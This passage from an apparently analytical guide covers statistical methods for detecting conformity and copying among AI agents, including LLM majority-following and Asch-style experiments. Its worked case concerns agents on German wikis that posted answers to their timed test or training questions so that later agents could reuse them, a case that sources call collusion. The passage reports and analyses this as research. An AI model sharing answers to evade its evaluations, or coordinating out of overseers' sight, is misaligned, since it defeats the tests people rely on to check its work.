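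In one of the simulations by Acerbi and colleagues, all individuals preferred the same variant, copying it whenever they met it but copying its rival only some of the time. Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, traced the resulting S-shaped curve to the way Acerbi and colleagues had pooled their runs. Every run began near an even split, and the preferred variant usually spread from there. That variant was A in about half the runs and B in the rest, so data for shares of A above 50 percent came mostly from runs where A was preferred, and data below 50 percent from runs where B was preferred. Each set formed a straight line, but the lines had different slopes and together resembled an S. When Smaldino and colleagues started the runs from the full range of shares, the S disappeared.

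Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’*, accepted this explanation but noted that real experiments pool groups too. If each group has its own stable preference, the pooled data can form the same misleading curve. The two sides also agreed that copying a few leaders produces an S-shaped curve. Smaldino and colleagues considered this a minor problem because it arose only with five or fewer leaders in a population of 100 or fewer, and a field researcher could easily spot such leaders. Acerbi and colleagues answered that such groups are common and that few, if any, studies had ruled leaders out.

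They also disagreed about how far back to count. An earlier model by the same critics had produced an S-shaped curve from random copying when it counted every act since the start of the simulation. Smaldino and colleagues found a straight line when they counted only the last ten acts, and a straight line still fitted better with windows of more than 2,000 acts. Much of the argument concerned a study of great tits that learned to open a puzzle box by sliding its door left or right. For each bird, the researchers had counted only other birds' solutions in the 245 seconds before its own first solution, which averaged about six. In their reply, Acerbi and colleagues multiplied six by 367 birds to get 2,202, and concluded that the study had exceeded the window size for which a straight line fitted better. But that limit applied to each bird's window, which contained about six acts. Acerbi, van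 Leeuwen and colleagues (2019), in *Author Correction*, withdrew the passage.

The correction removes one objection to the great tit study, but leaders and pooled preferences could still explain S-shaped curves in general. Both are plausible among AI agents. On Moltbook, for example, a few authors write much of the content. An exposure log controls for leaders, because agents that copy at random from what they saw have a *D* of 1 no matter who wrote it. Fitting a separate lean for each run or community controls for pooled preferences.

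The analyst must still decide whether *r* counts messages or authors, because the two can give different majorities. In one group of great tits, most solutions were on one side of the door, while most birds used the other. Similarly, if one agent posts nine messages for version 4 and three agents post one each for version 3, a conformist would tend to choose version 4 if it counts messages and version 3 if it counts authors. Fitting the curve separately with each measure shows which one predicts the choices better.

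### Conformity in counts over time

Without an exposure log, an analyst can still test whether a claim grows faster when it is more common. Geneticists call this frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's advantage depends on its share. Suppose 60 percent of a large population starts with A, and every agent sees all the messages. With a *D* of 2, the odds of holding A are squared in each round, so A's share rises to 69, 84 and then 96 percent. If agents instead count each A message as 1.5 messages, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 in each round, and the share rises to 69, 77 and then 84 percent. Both cases give 69 percent after one round, so the analyst needs a longer series or several claims at different levels of popularity to distinguish them.

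Mitchell Newberry and Joshua Plotkin developed a general method in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (2022). Their model gives each variant an expected growth rate that depends only on how common it is, and adds random changes from drift. They then find the growth rates that make the observed counts most probable. Because the model assumes the same relation between frequency and growth for all variants, they can combine hundreds of short series to estimate it. For baby names, they found that common names tended to decline and rare ones to grow, the opposite of conformity. Acerbi and Bentley had used turnover to reach a similar conclusion about recent American names.

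For AI agents, prior pull can leave the same pattern. In the earlier example, agents switch to version 4 at a rate of 3 percent per round and away from it at 1 percent. At these rates, one round raises version 4's share from 10 percent to 12.6 percent, a 26 percent increase, but lowers it from 90 percent to 89.4 percent. Version 4 gains when rare and loses when common, even though no agent avoids popular claims. The estimated curve therefore describes how the population changes, but identifying the cause requires other evidence.

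### How strongly a majority pulls language models

With language models, researchers can set the share in view themselves and ask for a choice as often as they like. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, did this with ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. *Science Advances* published the work in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. (De Marzo and Garcia also worked on the wiki study, with a different co-author.)

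Each simulation began with half the agents on one option and half on the other. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and asked it which opinion to support. The agents had no memory. The prompt did not mention agreement or offer a reward for it, whereas agents in naming games score points for matching. The options were the letters *k* and *z*, which the program randomly swapped to cancel any bias toward one letter. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models' bias toward "yes" was too strong for swapping to correct.

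De Marzo and colleagues describe the adoption curve with a single number, β, which they call the majority force. If *m* is the first option's share minus the second's, the probability of choosing the first is

*P* = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The curve fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities. Near an even split, β plays the same role as *D*. With 60 percent in view, *m* is 0.2, and a β of 2 gives a probability of 69 percent, just as a *D* of 2 does. The curves differ near unanimity. The formula with *D* makes an agent join a unanimous group with certainty, whereas a β of 1 leaves a 12 percent chance that it picks an option nobody supports.

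These defections determine whether a group can stay unanimous. In a unanimous group of *N* agents, roughly *N* × e^(−2β) would defect in the time it takes each agent to choose once. That number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln *N*, which is also the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive for full consensus. The threshold is 1.5 for 20 agents, 2.0 for 50 and 3.5 for 1,000. A group with a β between 1 and the threshold develops a lasting majority but does not become unanimous. For example, a group of 1,000 with a β of 1.5 settles at about 93 percent for one option. When β is below 1, the group hovers around an even split.

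The time to consensus grows in proportion to *N* under random copying, but only with the logarithm of *N* above the threshold, where even a very large group agrees quickly. Below the threshold, the time grows exponentially with *N*, so a large group will practically never agree.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full consensus in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards consensus but had not reached it after about ten choices per agent. For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each had a critical size beyond which consensus became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. The critical size rose roughly exponentially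 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo's time to consensus at 1,000 agents comes from one simulation, so some of the evidence for large groups is limited.

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) used the same prompt on six models, most of them newer, and reached a different explanation for the limit. Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model followed majorities equally well in groups of every size. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, β fell as the list grew. When Itkin added a tally of the two opinions to GPT-4o's prompt, the decline disappeared, which suggests that the model had trouble telling which opinion was more common in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had considered this possibility but found no major difference in simple counting tasks. Itkin's test is more direct because it changes the prompt for the decision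 itself, although a tally may also draw more attention to the majority.

The group-size limits in the two studies are not comparable because the studies define the limit differently. Itkin puts it where β falls to 1 and a majority can no longer sustain itself, which gives about 900 agents for GPT-4o. By the same rule, DeepSeek has no limit because its β stays near 1.9. By De Marzo and colleagues' rule, a β of 1.9 allows full consensus only up to about 45 agents. That rule depends on the shape of the curve near unanimity, which β alone may not capture. Itkin reports that agents always followed a 75 percent majority, but the curve with a β of 1.9 predicts that they would follow it only 87 percent of the time.

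The midpoint of the curve can also shift when an agent already has an opinion. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found S-shaped curves for agents in social networks. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70 percent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its opinion when only a minority did. Moving an agent from yes to no also took a different amount of pressure than moving it from no to yes. Such differences belong in the lean *a* rather than in *D*.

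Agents that see only a list of votes may follow majorities more closely than agents doing real work. On the public wiki, for example, agents copied roughly in proportion to what they saw.

### Experiments with a unanimous wrong answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Recent experiments put language models in a similar position and measure how often they give in. This rate shows how much weight a model gives to its own answer compared with everyone else's. It doesn't measure *D*, because when every visible answer is the same, *r* is 1 and even a neutral copier adopts that answer every time. A model that gives in 13 percent of the time is therefore copying much less than a neutral agent would.

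Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, first alone and then after six other agents had answered. When all six gave a wrong answer, the largest models of five families abandoned an average of 23.5 percent of the answers they had got right alone, ranging from 10 percent for Llama 3.1 405B to 39.7 percent for Gemma 2 27B. The average rose to 31.3 percent when the six had been right in earlier rounds before giving the wrong answer. Weng and colleagues report a higher "conformity rate" of 47.2 percent when the six had been wrong before and were now right, but this figure measures distrust, because a model that drops a correct answer then is moving away from the majority.

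Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, used a design that measures habits well. They asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill in the missing word in each of ten sentences 100 times. They then wrote multiple-choice questions that paired a model's most common answer with an alternative. Each model answered every question 100 times alone and 100 times at each of several group sizes, after being shown answers from invented participants who all chose the less popular word of the pair.

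When the alternative was a word the model had often written itself, ten participants raised its share by an average of 49 percentage points, with a range across models from 33 (Claude Opus 5.5) to 73 (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The average increase was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that was close in meaning to its usual word, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Agreement among peers shifted models between answers they already found plausible, but did not make them adopt an implausible one. These sentences have no single correct word, so the results are weak evidence about factual errors.

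The experiments disagree about how the size of the majority affects conformity, partly because they vary different things. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou kept the participants unanimous and changed their number. The average shift grew up to five participants, then changed by less than three points between five and ten, and for some models it shrank. Weng and colleagues kept six other agents and changed how many of them agreed. They found more conformity with larger majorities, especially when the sixth agent joined the other five. Yet their clearest example, Llama 3 70B, comes from the rounds that measure distrust. After rounds that had built up trust, Qwen2 72B conformed less to the larger majority, abandoning about 30 percent of its correct answers when all six agreed but 39.9 percent when one dissented. De Marzo and colleagues kept the share fixed and enlarged the whole group, which weakened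 the majority's influence on most models. The formula with *D* depends only on the share, so it predicts no effect of number in the first and last designs. An analyst should therefore record how many messages each agent saw and test whether the number matters after controlling for the share.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight models would follow seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Across nine tasks, the models adopted that answer in 13.3 percent of cases, although one small model had a rate of 40.8 percent and no other exceeded 16.9 percent. The rate rose to 16.7 percent when the prompt assigned the peers to the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when it assigned them to another. Even meaningless labels such as Group Blue and Group Green had an effect. One dissenter sharply reduces conformity in people, but a correct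 peer from the same group as the majority made no significant difference to the models. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the correct peer to the other, conformity rose to 21.4 percent. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate with unlabelled peers to 6.7 percent and removed most of the group effects.

The wording of a prompt can change how often a model follows the majority, even when no agent has better information than the others. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked six models to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave each model a private preference and said that its peers preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models followed their peers more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1's votes hardly changed when the ballot was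 public, but the model followed its peers much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. An estimate of *D* or β therefore applies to a model under particular instructions, and an analyst should measure it again if the instructions change.

### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

Conformity can turn a weak initial bias into near-unanimous agreement. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, models debates with the same kind of physics as De Marzo and colleagues. It predicts that a group will settle on a biased answer once conformity passes a threshold, which depends on the agents' initial bias and on noise such as the sampling temperature. Experiments with two invented tasks matched the prediction, though the transition was gradual rather than sudden because the groups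 were small.

De Marzo and colleagues' curve shows how this works if a constant represents the lean. Suppose each agent picks A 55 percent of the time when it sees no messages, and a large group starts from an even split:

| β | Share of A in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 1.5 | 95% |

The agents' individual answers are split almost evenly, so an observer who sees 95 percent agreement might wrongly infer strong evidence for A. The outcome also depends on where the group starts. With a β of 1.5, a large group that begins with 90 percent on B stays near 90 percent on B, even though every agent leans towards A. De Marzo told ScienceAlert about a similar effect in more recent work, in which conformity led groups of individually aligned agents to settle into misaligned states, and reversing the conditions did not simply undo the change.

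*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* found that mixing different kinds of agents made a biased consensus less likely. The results also held for investment decisions and for models that judge other models' answers. However, the debates were short and simple, and the analysis reduced each reply to one of two positions. Agents may behave differently in real debates where they exchange evidence.

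### When similar agents gather

Agents' choices can match the posts around them even when the agents aren't copying. Suppose two communities attract agents built on different models, so 80 percent of the posts in one name version 4, compared with 20 percent in the other. If newcomers resemble existing members, they will name version 4 at the same rates. The estimated *D* will then be exactly 1, as under neutral copying, even if no newcomer read any posts. Social scientists call this sorting, as opposed to influence.

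In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for sorting on Moltbook. They used embeddings to measure the similarity of 377,018 posts from 42 communities over 18 weeks. Posts within a community became more alike in 23 communities, and the trend was statistically significant in 12. Eight others became significantly more varied. If agents were adapting to their communities, those that stayed longest should have converged. But none of the communities that converged overall showed significant convergence among agents active in at least ten of the weeks.

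Newcomers already resembled their communities when they arrived. An agent's first post had a similarity of 0.47 to the average post in its own community, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other community. Newcomers were closer to their own community in 41 of the 42 communities. Agents whose posts were more typical of their community also stayed active slightly longer, for 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4. Li and colleagues conclude that communities develop their own language mainly by attracting and keeping agents that already fit.

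The evidence against slow adaptation is fairly good, but the evidence that newcomers had not copied anyone is weaker. An agent can read a community's posts before writing its first, so it could copy them immediately and appear to have matched on arrival. Subject matter could also explain the match, since a first post in a cybersecurity community will probably be about cybersecurity. Li and colleagues found that agents' public profiles explained only 5.6 percent of the variation in similarity on arrival, but they did not have the agents' private instructions, which may determine both where an agent posts and what it writes. Their measure also covers the overall content and style of posts, so it could miss an agent that adopts a new claim within hours but keeps the same style for months.

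In an experiment, researchers can rule out sorting by assigning agents to communities at random, or by choosing at random which messages each agent sees. With an existing log, they can compare newcomers to the same community who happened to see different pages. In the community where 80 percent of posts name version 4, some newcomers will have arrived when six of the ten latest posts named it, and others when all ten did. If sorting explains everything, about 80 percent of both groups will name version 4. If newcomers copy at random from the latest posts, about 60 percent of the first group and 100 percent of the second will name it. The comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise alike. It can still mislead if many newcomers from one owner arrive at once, or if a news event changes both the posts and the newcomers' answers.

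## A worked case: AI agents copying one another on a public wiki

Few logs of AI agents outside the laboratory are detailed enough to test directly for copying. One exception comes from May and June 2026, when thousands of agents left notes for one another on a few small German wikis. Four researchers released the logs that September with their report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. Each had to answer a series of timed questions, usually five, by looking up numbers on public statistics sites. The researchers could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

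An agent kept no memory after its run ended, so later agents could learn from earlier ones only through what remained on the wikis. Agents that were further along posted their questions and answers for others with the same task. De Marzo and colleagues studied the 1,201 accounts that wrote at least once on a page about a task. They left out 1,898 others, many of which only posted links, but including them hardly changed the results. They reconstructed what each newcomer could see on the page it edited and in the list of recent edits, and used this to study how it chose a page, a name and a way of wording its message.

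### Choosing a page

For their first edit on a task page, 403 accounts created a new page and 798 added to an existing one. When agents added to a page that was new to them, 89 percent of the time the page had received at least one of the last 100 edits. Their probability of choosing a page rose almost in proportion to its share of those edits, with a slope of 0.87 (exact proportionality would give 1).

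A page with many recent edits usually has many authors too, so the agents might have been choosing pages for their popularity rather than their visibility. De Marzo and colleagues separated the two effects by holding the number of edits or authors within a fixed range while the other varied. Visibility mattered much more. Among pages with 3 to 11 authors, agents were eight times as likely to choose a page with ten recent edits as a page with one. Among pages with 3 to 8 recent edits, they were about 2.3 times as likely to choose a page with a few authors as one with hardly any, but further authors, up to fifty, made no difference.

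They then simulated agents that create a page with probability 0.26, the observed rate of page creation, and otherwise pick a random line from the last 100 edits. Every edit puts a page at the top of the list, so pages that happen to get early edits attract more agents. In the simulation, 8.4 percent of pages gathered at least ten authors, compared with 9.7 percent on the wiki, and 0.5 percent gathered at least forty, compared with 0.7 percent. They did not tune the 0.26 to fit the number of authors per page, so the close match is a success for the model.

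A slope of 1 may still not be evidence of copying, because agents needed pages about their own tasks. Suppose 40 percent of the agents active at some moment have the same task and write on the same page. That page will hold about 40 percent of recent edits, and about 40 percent of newcomers will choose it, even if they ignore every other page. This is the sorting problem again, and it also produces a slope of 1. Because the 679 task pages belonged to only 41 families of tasks, an analyst could run a stricter test by checking whether agents still favoured recently edited pages when choosing among pages for the same task.

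### Choosing a name

The agents made up usernames such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. De Marzo and colleagues split these at the capital letters, which here gives Open, AI, Research, Helper and May. For each of eight common elements, such as Scout and Helper, they compared the share of new names containing it with its share of the previous thirty names. The two shares were nearly equal. If Scout appeared in two in ten recent names, it also appeared in about two in ten new ones.

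The points on a graph like this can fall on the diagonal even if no agent copies another. Suppose every agent has a 25 percent chance of putting Agent in its name and a 10 percent chance of putting Scout in it, regardless of the names it sees. Then about 25 percent of both recent and new names will contain Agent, and about 10 percent of both will contain Scout, so both points will lie on the diagonal.

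The timing is better evidence of copying. When De Marzo and colleagues predicted a newcomer's name from earlier names, the last thirty had a coefficient of 0.83 and the thirty before them had 0.19. If the agents were following fixed habits, the two sets would predict the name equally well. In a separate comparison, the names of agents who had already written on the page where the newcomer first wrote had a coefficient of 0.64, and the last thirty names across the wiki had 0.37.

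Fixed habits cannot explain these differences, but changes in the agents' tasks might. For example, "OECD" became common in agents' names on 20 June, and the OECD was one of the sources of the questions. Agents that received OECD questions on the same day may have independently put the source in their names. They would also have written on the same pages, which would make the earlier writers on those pages look influential.

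### Choosing the wording

The third choice is the most informative, because many of the alternatives have little to do with the task. De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 pairs of competing forms and compared each account's first use with the share of that form already on the page:

| Kind of wording | Example | Pairs | Slope | Sum of the two floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question | 2 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
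| Near-synonyms | "relay" or "bridge" | 7 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Habits of style | "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | 8 | 0.86 | 0.28 |

A floor is the probability that an agent writes a form when it can see only the other one. For example, agents that saw only "confirmed" on the page still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14 percent of the time. If μ_A and μ_B are the floors for forms A and B, and ρ is the share of A in view, the probability of writing A is

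*P* = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ.

De Marzo and colleagues interpret the floors as habits: agents sometimes write what they would have written anyway. This is prior pull, and copying cannot remove it. Suppose the floors are 0.21 for A and 0.07 for B, which add up to 0.28, the average for habits of style. If A starts at 10 percent, the next round of writers uses it 0.21 + 0.72 × 0.1 = 28 percent of the time. Wherever A starts, its share moves towards 0.21/0.28, or 75 percent, and after seven rounds only a tenth of the original distance remains. For terms coined on the wiki, where the floors add up to 0.09, closing the same fraction of the distance takes about 24 rounds. An early accident therefore affects invented terms for much longer than capital letters.

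The estimated floors probably include more than habit. An agent may have copied a form from a page that the reconstruction left out. Agents also repeated themselves, and the floors are estimated from all uses, not just first uses. For habits of style, when the form on the page differed from the one an agent had used before, the agent followed the page only about half the time. Repetition may explain why the slope for these habits is 0.86 rather than the 0.72 implied by floors that add up to 0.28. Pooling eight pairs with different typical shares can also steepen the slope, as it can with names.

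In 348 cases, the majority form on the page differed from the majority form among the last thirty uses elsewhere. Agents followed the page 72 percent of the time. The page may have mattered even more than this suggests, because an agent copying at random from a page with a 75 percent majority would use another form a quarter of the time. For both names and wording, the page was the best predictor, followed by recent edits elsewhere. For names, older edits added little.

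The straight lines also do not rule out mild conformity, because habits can hide it, and De Marzo and colleagues did not fit an S-shaped curve for comparison.

Their final simulation combined the rules for pages and wording. As on the wiki, pages were consistent internally but differed from one another. Two uses on the same page were 15 percentage points more likely to match than two uses on different pages, compared with 19 points on the wiki. Some of that four-point gap could come from agents on the wiki repeating their own wording, since the simulated agents can forget what they wrote before.

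A reanalysis of the same record supports this explanation. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) examined 27,162 pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours. The two edits came from different accounts in 88.6 percent of pairs, significantly less often than when the account names were shuffled at random. Agents thus tended to edit the same page repeatedly. This is consistent with copying, but it shows why counting first uses is safer than counting all uses.

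Murtuza's first version of the test seemed to show strong coordination between agents, but it had mistakenly kept only pairs written by different accounts before shuffling the names. This made the observed count the highest possible, so the result would have been significant whatever the agents had done. An analyst should select the pairs without looking at who wrote them.

### Do the name counts fit random copying?

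De Marzo and colleagues also compared the names with a neutral model in which each newcomer builds a name from three pieces. For each piece, the newcomer has a 93 percent chance of copying from one of the last thirty names and a 7 percent chance of inventing a new piece. The simulation produced 252 distinct pieces, compared with 256 on the wiki. The most common piece appeared 477 times in the simulation and 432 times on the wiki.

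The first match is almost automatic, because 1,201 agents who each choose three pieces and invent 7 percent of them will produce about 1,201 × 3 × 0.07 = 252 new pieces however they copy the rest. De Marzo and colleagues also chose the 7 percent to match these two figures. The second match is looser than it looks, because real names averaged 3.44 pieces, not three. As a share of all pieces, the leading piece made up about 13 percent in the simulation and 10.5 percent on the wiki. The shape of the whole distribution is better evidence, and the model followed it over a roughly hundredfold range of counts.

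The progeny distribution of O'Dwyer and Kandler provides a cross-check without a simulation. The real names contain 4,128 pieces of 256 kinds, so the estimated ratio of disappearances to copies is 4,128/(4,128 − 256) = 1.066. This implies an innovation rate of 6.2 percent and an exponential decline that sets in near 230 uses. The formula then predicts how many pieces should be very common:

| Minimum number of uses | Pieces predicted | Pieces observed |
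|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 | 7 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 300 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 400 | 1.9 | 2 |

The formula fits the common pieces remarkably well, given that its one parameter comes only from the totals. But common pieces are easier to fit than rare ones. The formula also predicts that about 132 pieces appear only once. This count is worth checking against the released data, because names in South Australia looked neutral when the analysis left out the rare ones.

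The formula also assumes a long, steady process and independent variants, and the record fits neither assumption. Most of the wiki's activity fell within one week, with 505 new accounts on 16 June alone. Eight pieces account for almost half of all uses, and the two most common, Open and AI, are mostly halves of the single word OpenAI. A model made by OpenAI might well call itself OpenAI without seeing others do so, and the counts cannot be used to separate this tendency from copying.

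Turnover does not settle the question either. About two of the five most common pieces changed from one day to the next. With 7 percent innovation, the turnover rule predicts 1.3 new entries per round, but one day can contain many rounds. Each newcomer could copy from the last thirty names, so if thirty newcomers count as one round, 16 June had about 17 rounds. A fair comparison would simulate the actual arrivals and list the top five pieces for each simulated day.

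The names agents use on other sites could help measure the prior pull. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding other sites where such agents had gathered. If agents that had never seen the wiki also called themselves Helper and Scout, the wiki's agents probably used these name pieces out of habit. The comparison would have to exclude sites that volunteers found by searching for familiar names.

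Some names may also spread because agents like them. In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Price and colleagues (2026) followed names that agents coined for things such as tools and plans in about 2.6 million messages from simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Exposure to a name was associated with adopting it, as on the wiki, but in the towns and on the social network agents adopted shorter names more often. Agents may find short names more appealing, or they may give short names to the things they need to mention most. An analyst could look for the same pattern on the wiki by comparing short and long pieces that newcomers had seen equally often.

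### Renamed accounts and unseen reading

The adoption curves are stronger evidence of copying than the name counts because they connect each choice to what the agent could see. But they depend on an accurate record of who made each choice and what was visible at the time. De Marzo and colleagues argue that runs that changed their names could make copying look weaker, but they could also make it look stronger. Suppose a run writes "R4" three times on a page, changes its name and writes "R4" again. The analysis would count a newcomer whose first use matches everything on the page, although the agent only repeated itself. Similarly, a run that changes its name from ResearchHelper to ResearchScout would appear to copy "Research" from another agent. Repeating the analysis without new accounts that closely resemble one that has just stopped writing would show how much name changes affect the results.

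*how good are slop vestigators*, which uses the record to test AI models as investigators, notes that the record contains wiki content and site records but no model transcripts, so outsiders cannot check which pages the agents read. If the reconstruction is wrong at random, the curves will tend to be too flat and understate how strong the copying was. Errors related to the task could make copying look stronger than it was.

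The moderator's deletions offer a partial solution. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. This order has nothing to do with whether a page used "relay" or "bridge", so an analyst could compare newcomers with the same task before and after a page was deleted. If newcomers were copying the page's wording, that wording should be less common among those who arrived after the deletion. The sample may be small, since only 292 of 4,024 pages were missing when the agents' main activity ended on 22 June.

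Agents typically finished editing a page within about an hour of its first edit, so most pages would have gone quiet even without a deletion. Murtuza found that pages received about 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before, and suggests that deletion suppressed activity, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate that effect from the normal decline.

### Did correct answers spread further?

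De Marzo and colleagues argue that whoever writes first can steer such a population, and that claims about the right answer would be among the easiest things to plant. Their three tests do not establish this. "R4" and "#4" work equally well, so an agent loses nothing by copying either. But copying a wrong answer could make it fail its task, and an agent with enough time could look up the number instead of copying it.

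Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes posted answers that others with the same questions later used. But neither De Marzo and colleagues nor Murtuza tested whether correct answers spread further than wrong ones. It should be possible to test this from the record, because the answers were numbers that anyone can check against the statistics sites, preferably as they appeared at the time.

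The analyst would mark each posted answer as right or wrong, then find later agents that could see both kinds before they posted their own. The analyst would compare how often these agents posted right answers with how often agents that could see no answer did, because agents that looked up the number themselves would post right answers without copying.

Suppose agents with no answer in view post the right number 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are all different. Now 100 other agents each see one right and one wrong answer. Half of them look up the number with the same accuracy, and the other half copy one of the two answers:

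| | Right answer | Visible wrong answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers choose at random | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| Copiers choose the right answer 80% of the time | 70 | 10 | 20 |

In the first row, right answers outnumber copied wrong answers by 55 to 25, although the copiers had no preference. The 20 other wrong answers came from agents that looked up the number. Such agents make these errors 40 percent of the time, so 50 agents must have looked it up, and 30 of them got it right. That leaves 25 copied right answers, the same as the number of copied wrong ones. In the second row, the same subtraction leaves 40 copied right answers and 10 copied wrong ones, which would be evidence that copiers favoured correct answers.

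The comparison should stay within the same question and round, because agents had much less time after the first question and may have looked up numbers less accurately. Agents may also post the same wrong number without copying, for example if several of them read the wrong column of the same table. The agents that saw no answer would show how often this happens.

Missing posts are harder to correct for. An agent could use an answer from the wiki without posting it again, and the record does not include what agents submitted for their tasks. According to collusion.wiki, the main wiki also saved only edits longer than 64 characters. An agent that posted just a number may be missing from the record, so the test would mostly cover agents that wrote longer messages.

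## Running the same population many times and at several sizes

The agents on the wiki had only one history, so if "relay" beat "bridge" on a page, the record cannot show whether "relay" would have won a second time. Researchers who run their own agents can find out by clearing the agents' memories, restoring the starting state and letting the group choose again. If drift decides the outcome, each claim will win in proportion to its starting share over many runs. If selection favours one claim, that claim will win more often than its starting share predicts.

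### Eight parallel music markets

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts tried the same idea on people. They invited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some listeners saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each entered one of eight "worlds" at random and also saw how often earlier listeners in that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, so the worlds differed only by chance.

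The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. To measure this, Salganik and colleagues took the average difference in a song's share of downloads between pairs of worlds. For comparison, they randomly split the listeners who saw no download counts into two halves, 1,000 times, and measured the difference between the halves. The worlds differed more than the halves did. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than among the listeners who saw no counts. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which ranked the songs by popularity instead of placing them at random in a grid.

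The songs that solitary listeners liked most rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues call a song's popularity among solitary listeners its quality, although it measures only the song's appeal to those listeners. Someone who saw only one world could easily have attributed all its hits to quality.

The starting state can matter as much as luck. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later music market with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A test with AI agents should therefore use several starting states and run each one many times.

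### How many runs are enough

Suppose a researcher starts a group of twenty coding agents, ten on version 3 and ten on version 4, and runs it ten times. Under drift, each version wins half the time, so all 1,024 possible sequences of winners are equally likely. Version 4 wins eight or more runs in 56 of these sequences, or 5.5 percent. Eight or more wins for version 3 are equally likely, so the two-sided *p* is 0.11, which is too high to reject drift at the 5 percent level. Nine wins in ten give 0.02, and ten in ten give 0.002. With five runs, even winning all five gives 0.06, so the test needs at least six runs.

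An even split is weak evidence for drift, because five wins in ten runs are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 19 to 81 percent.

The comparison with drift must use the starting shares. If version 4 starts with fifteen of the twenty agents, it wins ten runs in a row 5.6 percent of the time under drift alone. More claims make each run more informative. If ten claims start with equal shares, the same one wins three runs in a row only 1 percent of the time under drift.

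This test can also distinguish a preference for one claim from conformity, which speeds up agreement but leaves two evenly matched claims with equal chances of winning.

### Naming games

Most such experiments with language models use a naming game. Two agents from a larger group each pick a word from a list, and they succeed if they pick the same one. Each then plays with other partners. No agent sees the whole group or has an incentive to make it agree, yet the group often ends up using a single word.

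Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran this game with groups of 24 agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each agent received 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch, and could see its last five interactions. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a group. With ten letters to choose from, groups built on four models all reached agreement. Three of the models needed about 15 rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. A round is as many interactions as there are agents. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

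Flint Ashery and colleagues then reduced the choice to the letters Q and M and ran each model 40 times:

| Model | First choices for M | Runs won by M | Two-sided *p* under drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | below 0.000001 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | below 0.000001 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | below 0.000001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 0.08 |

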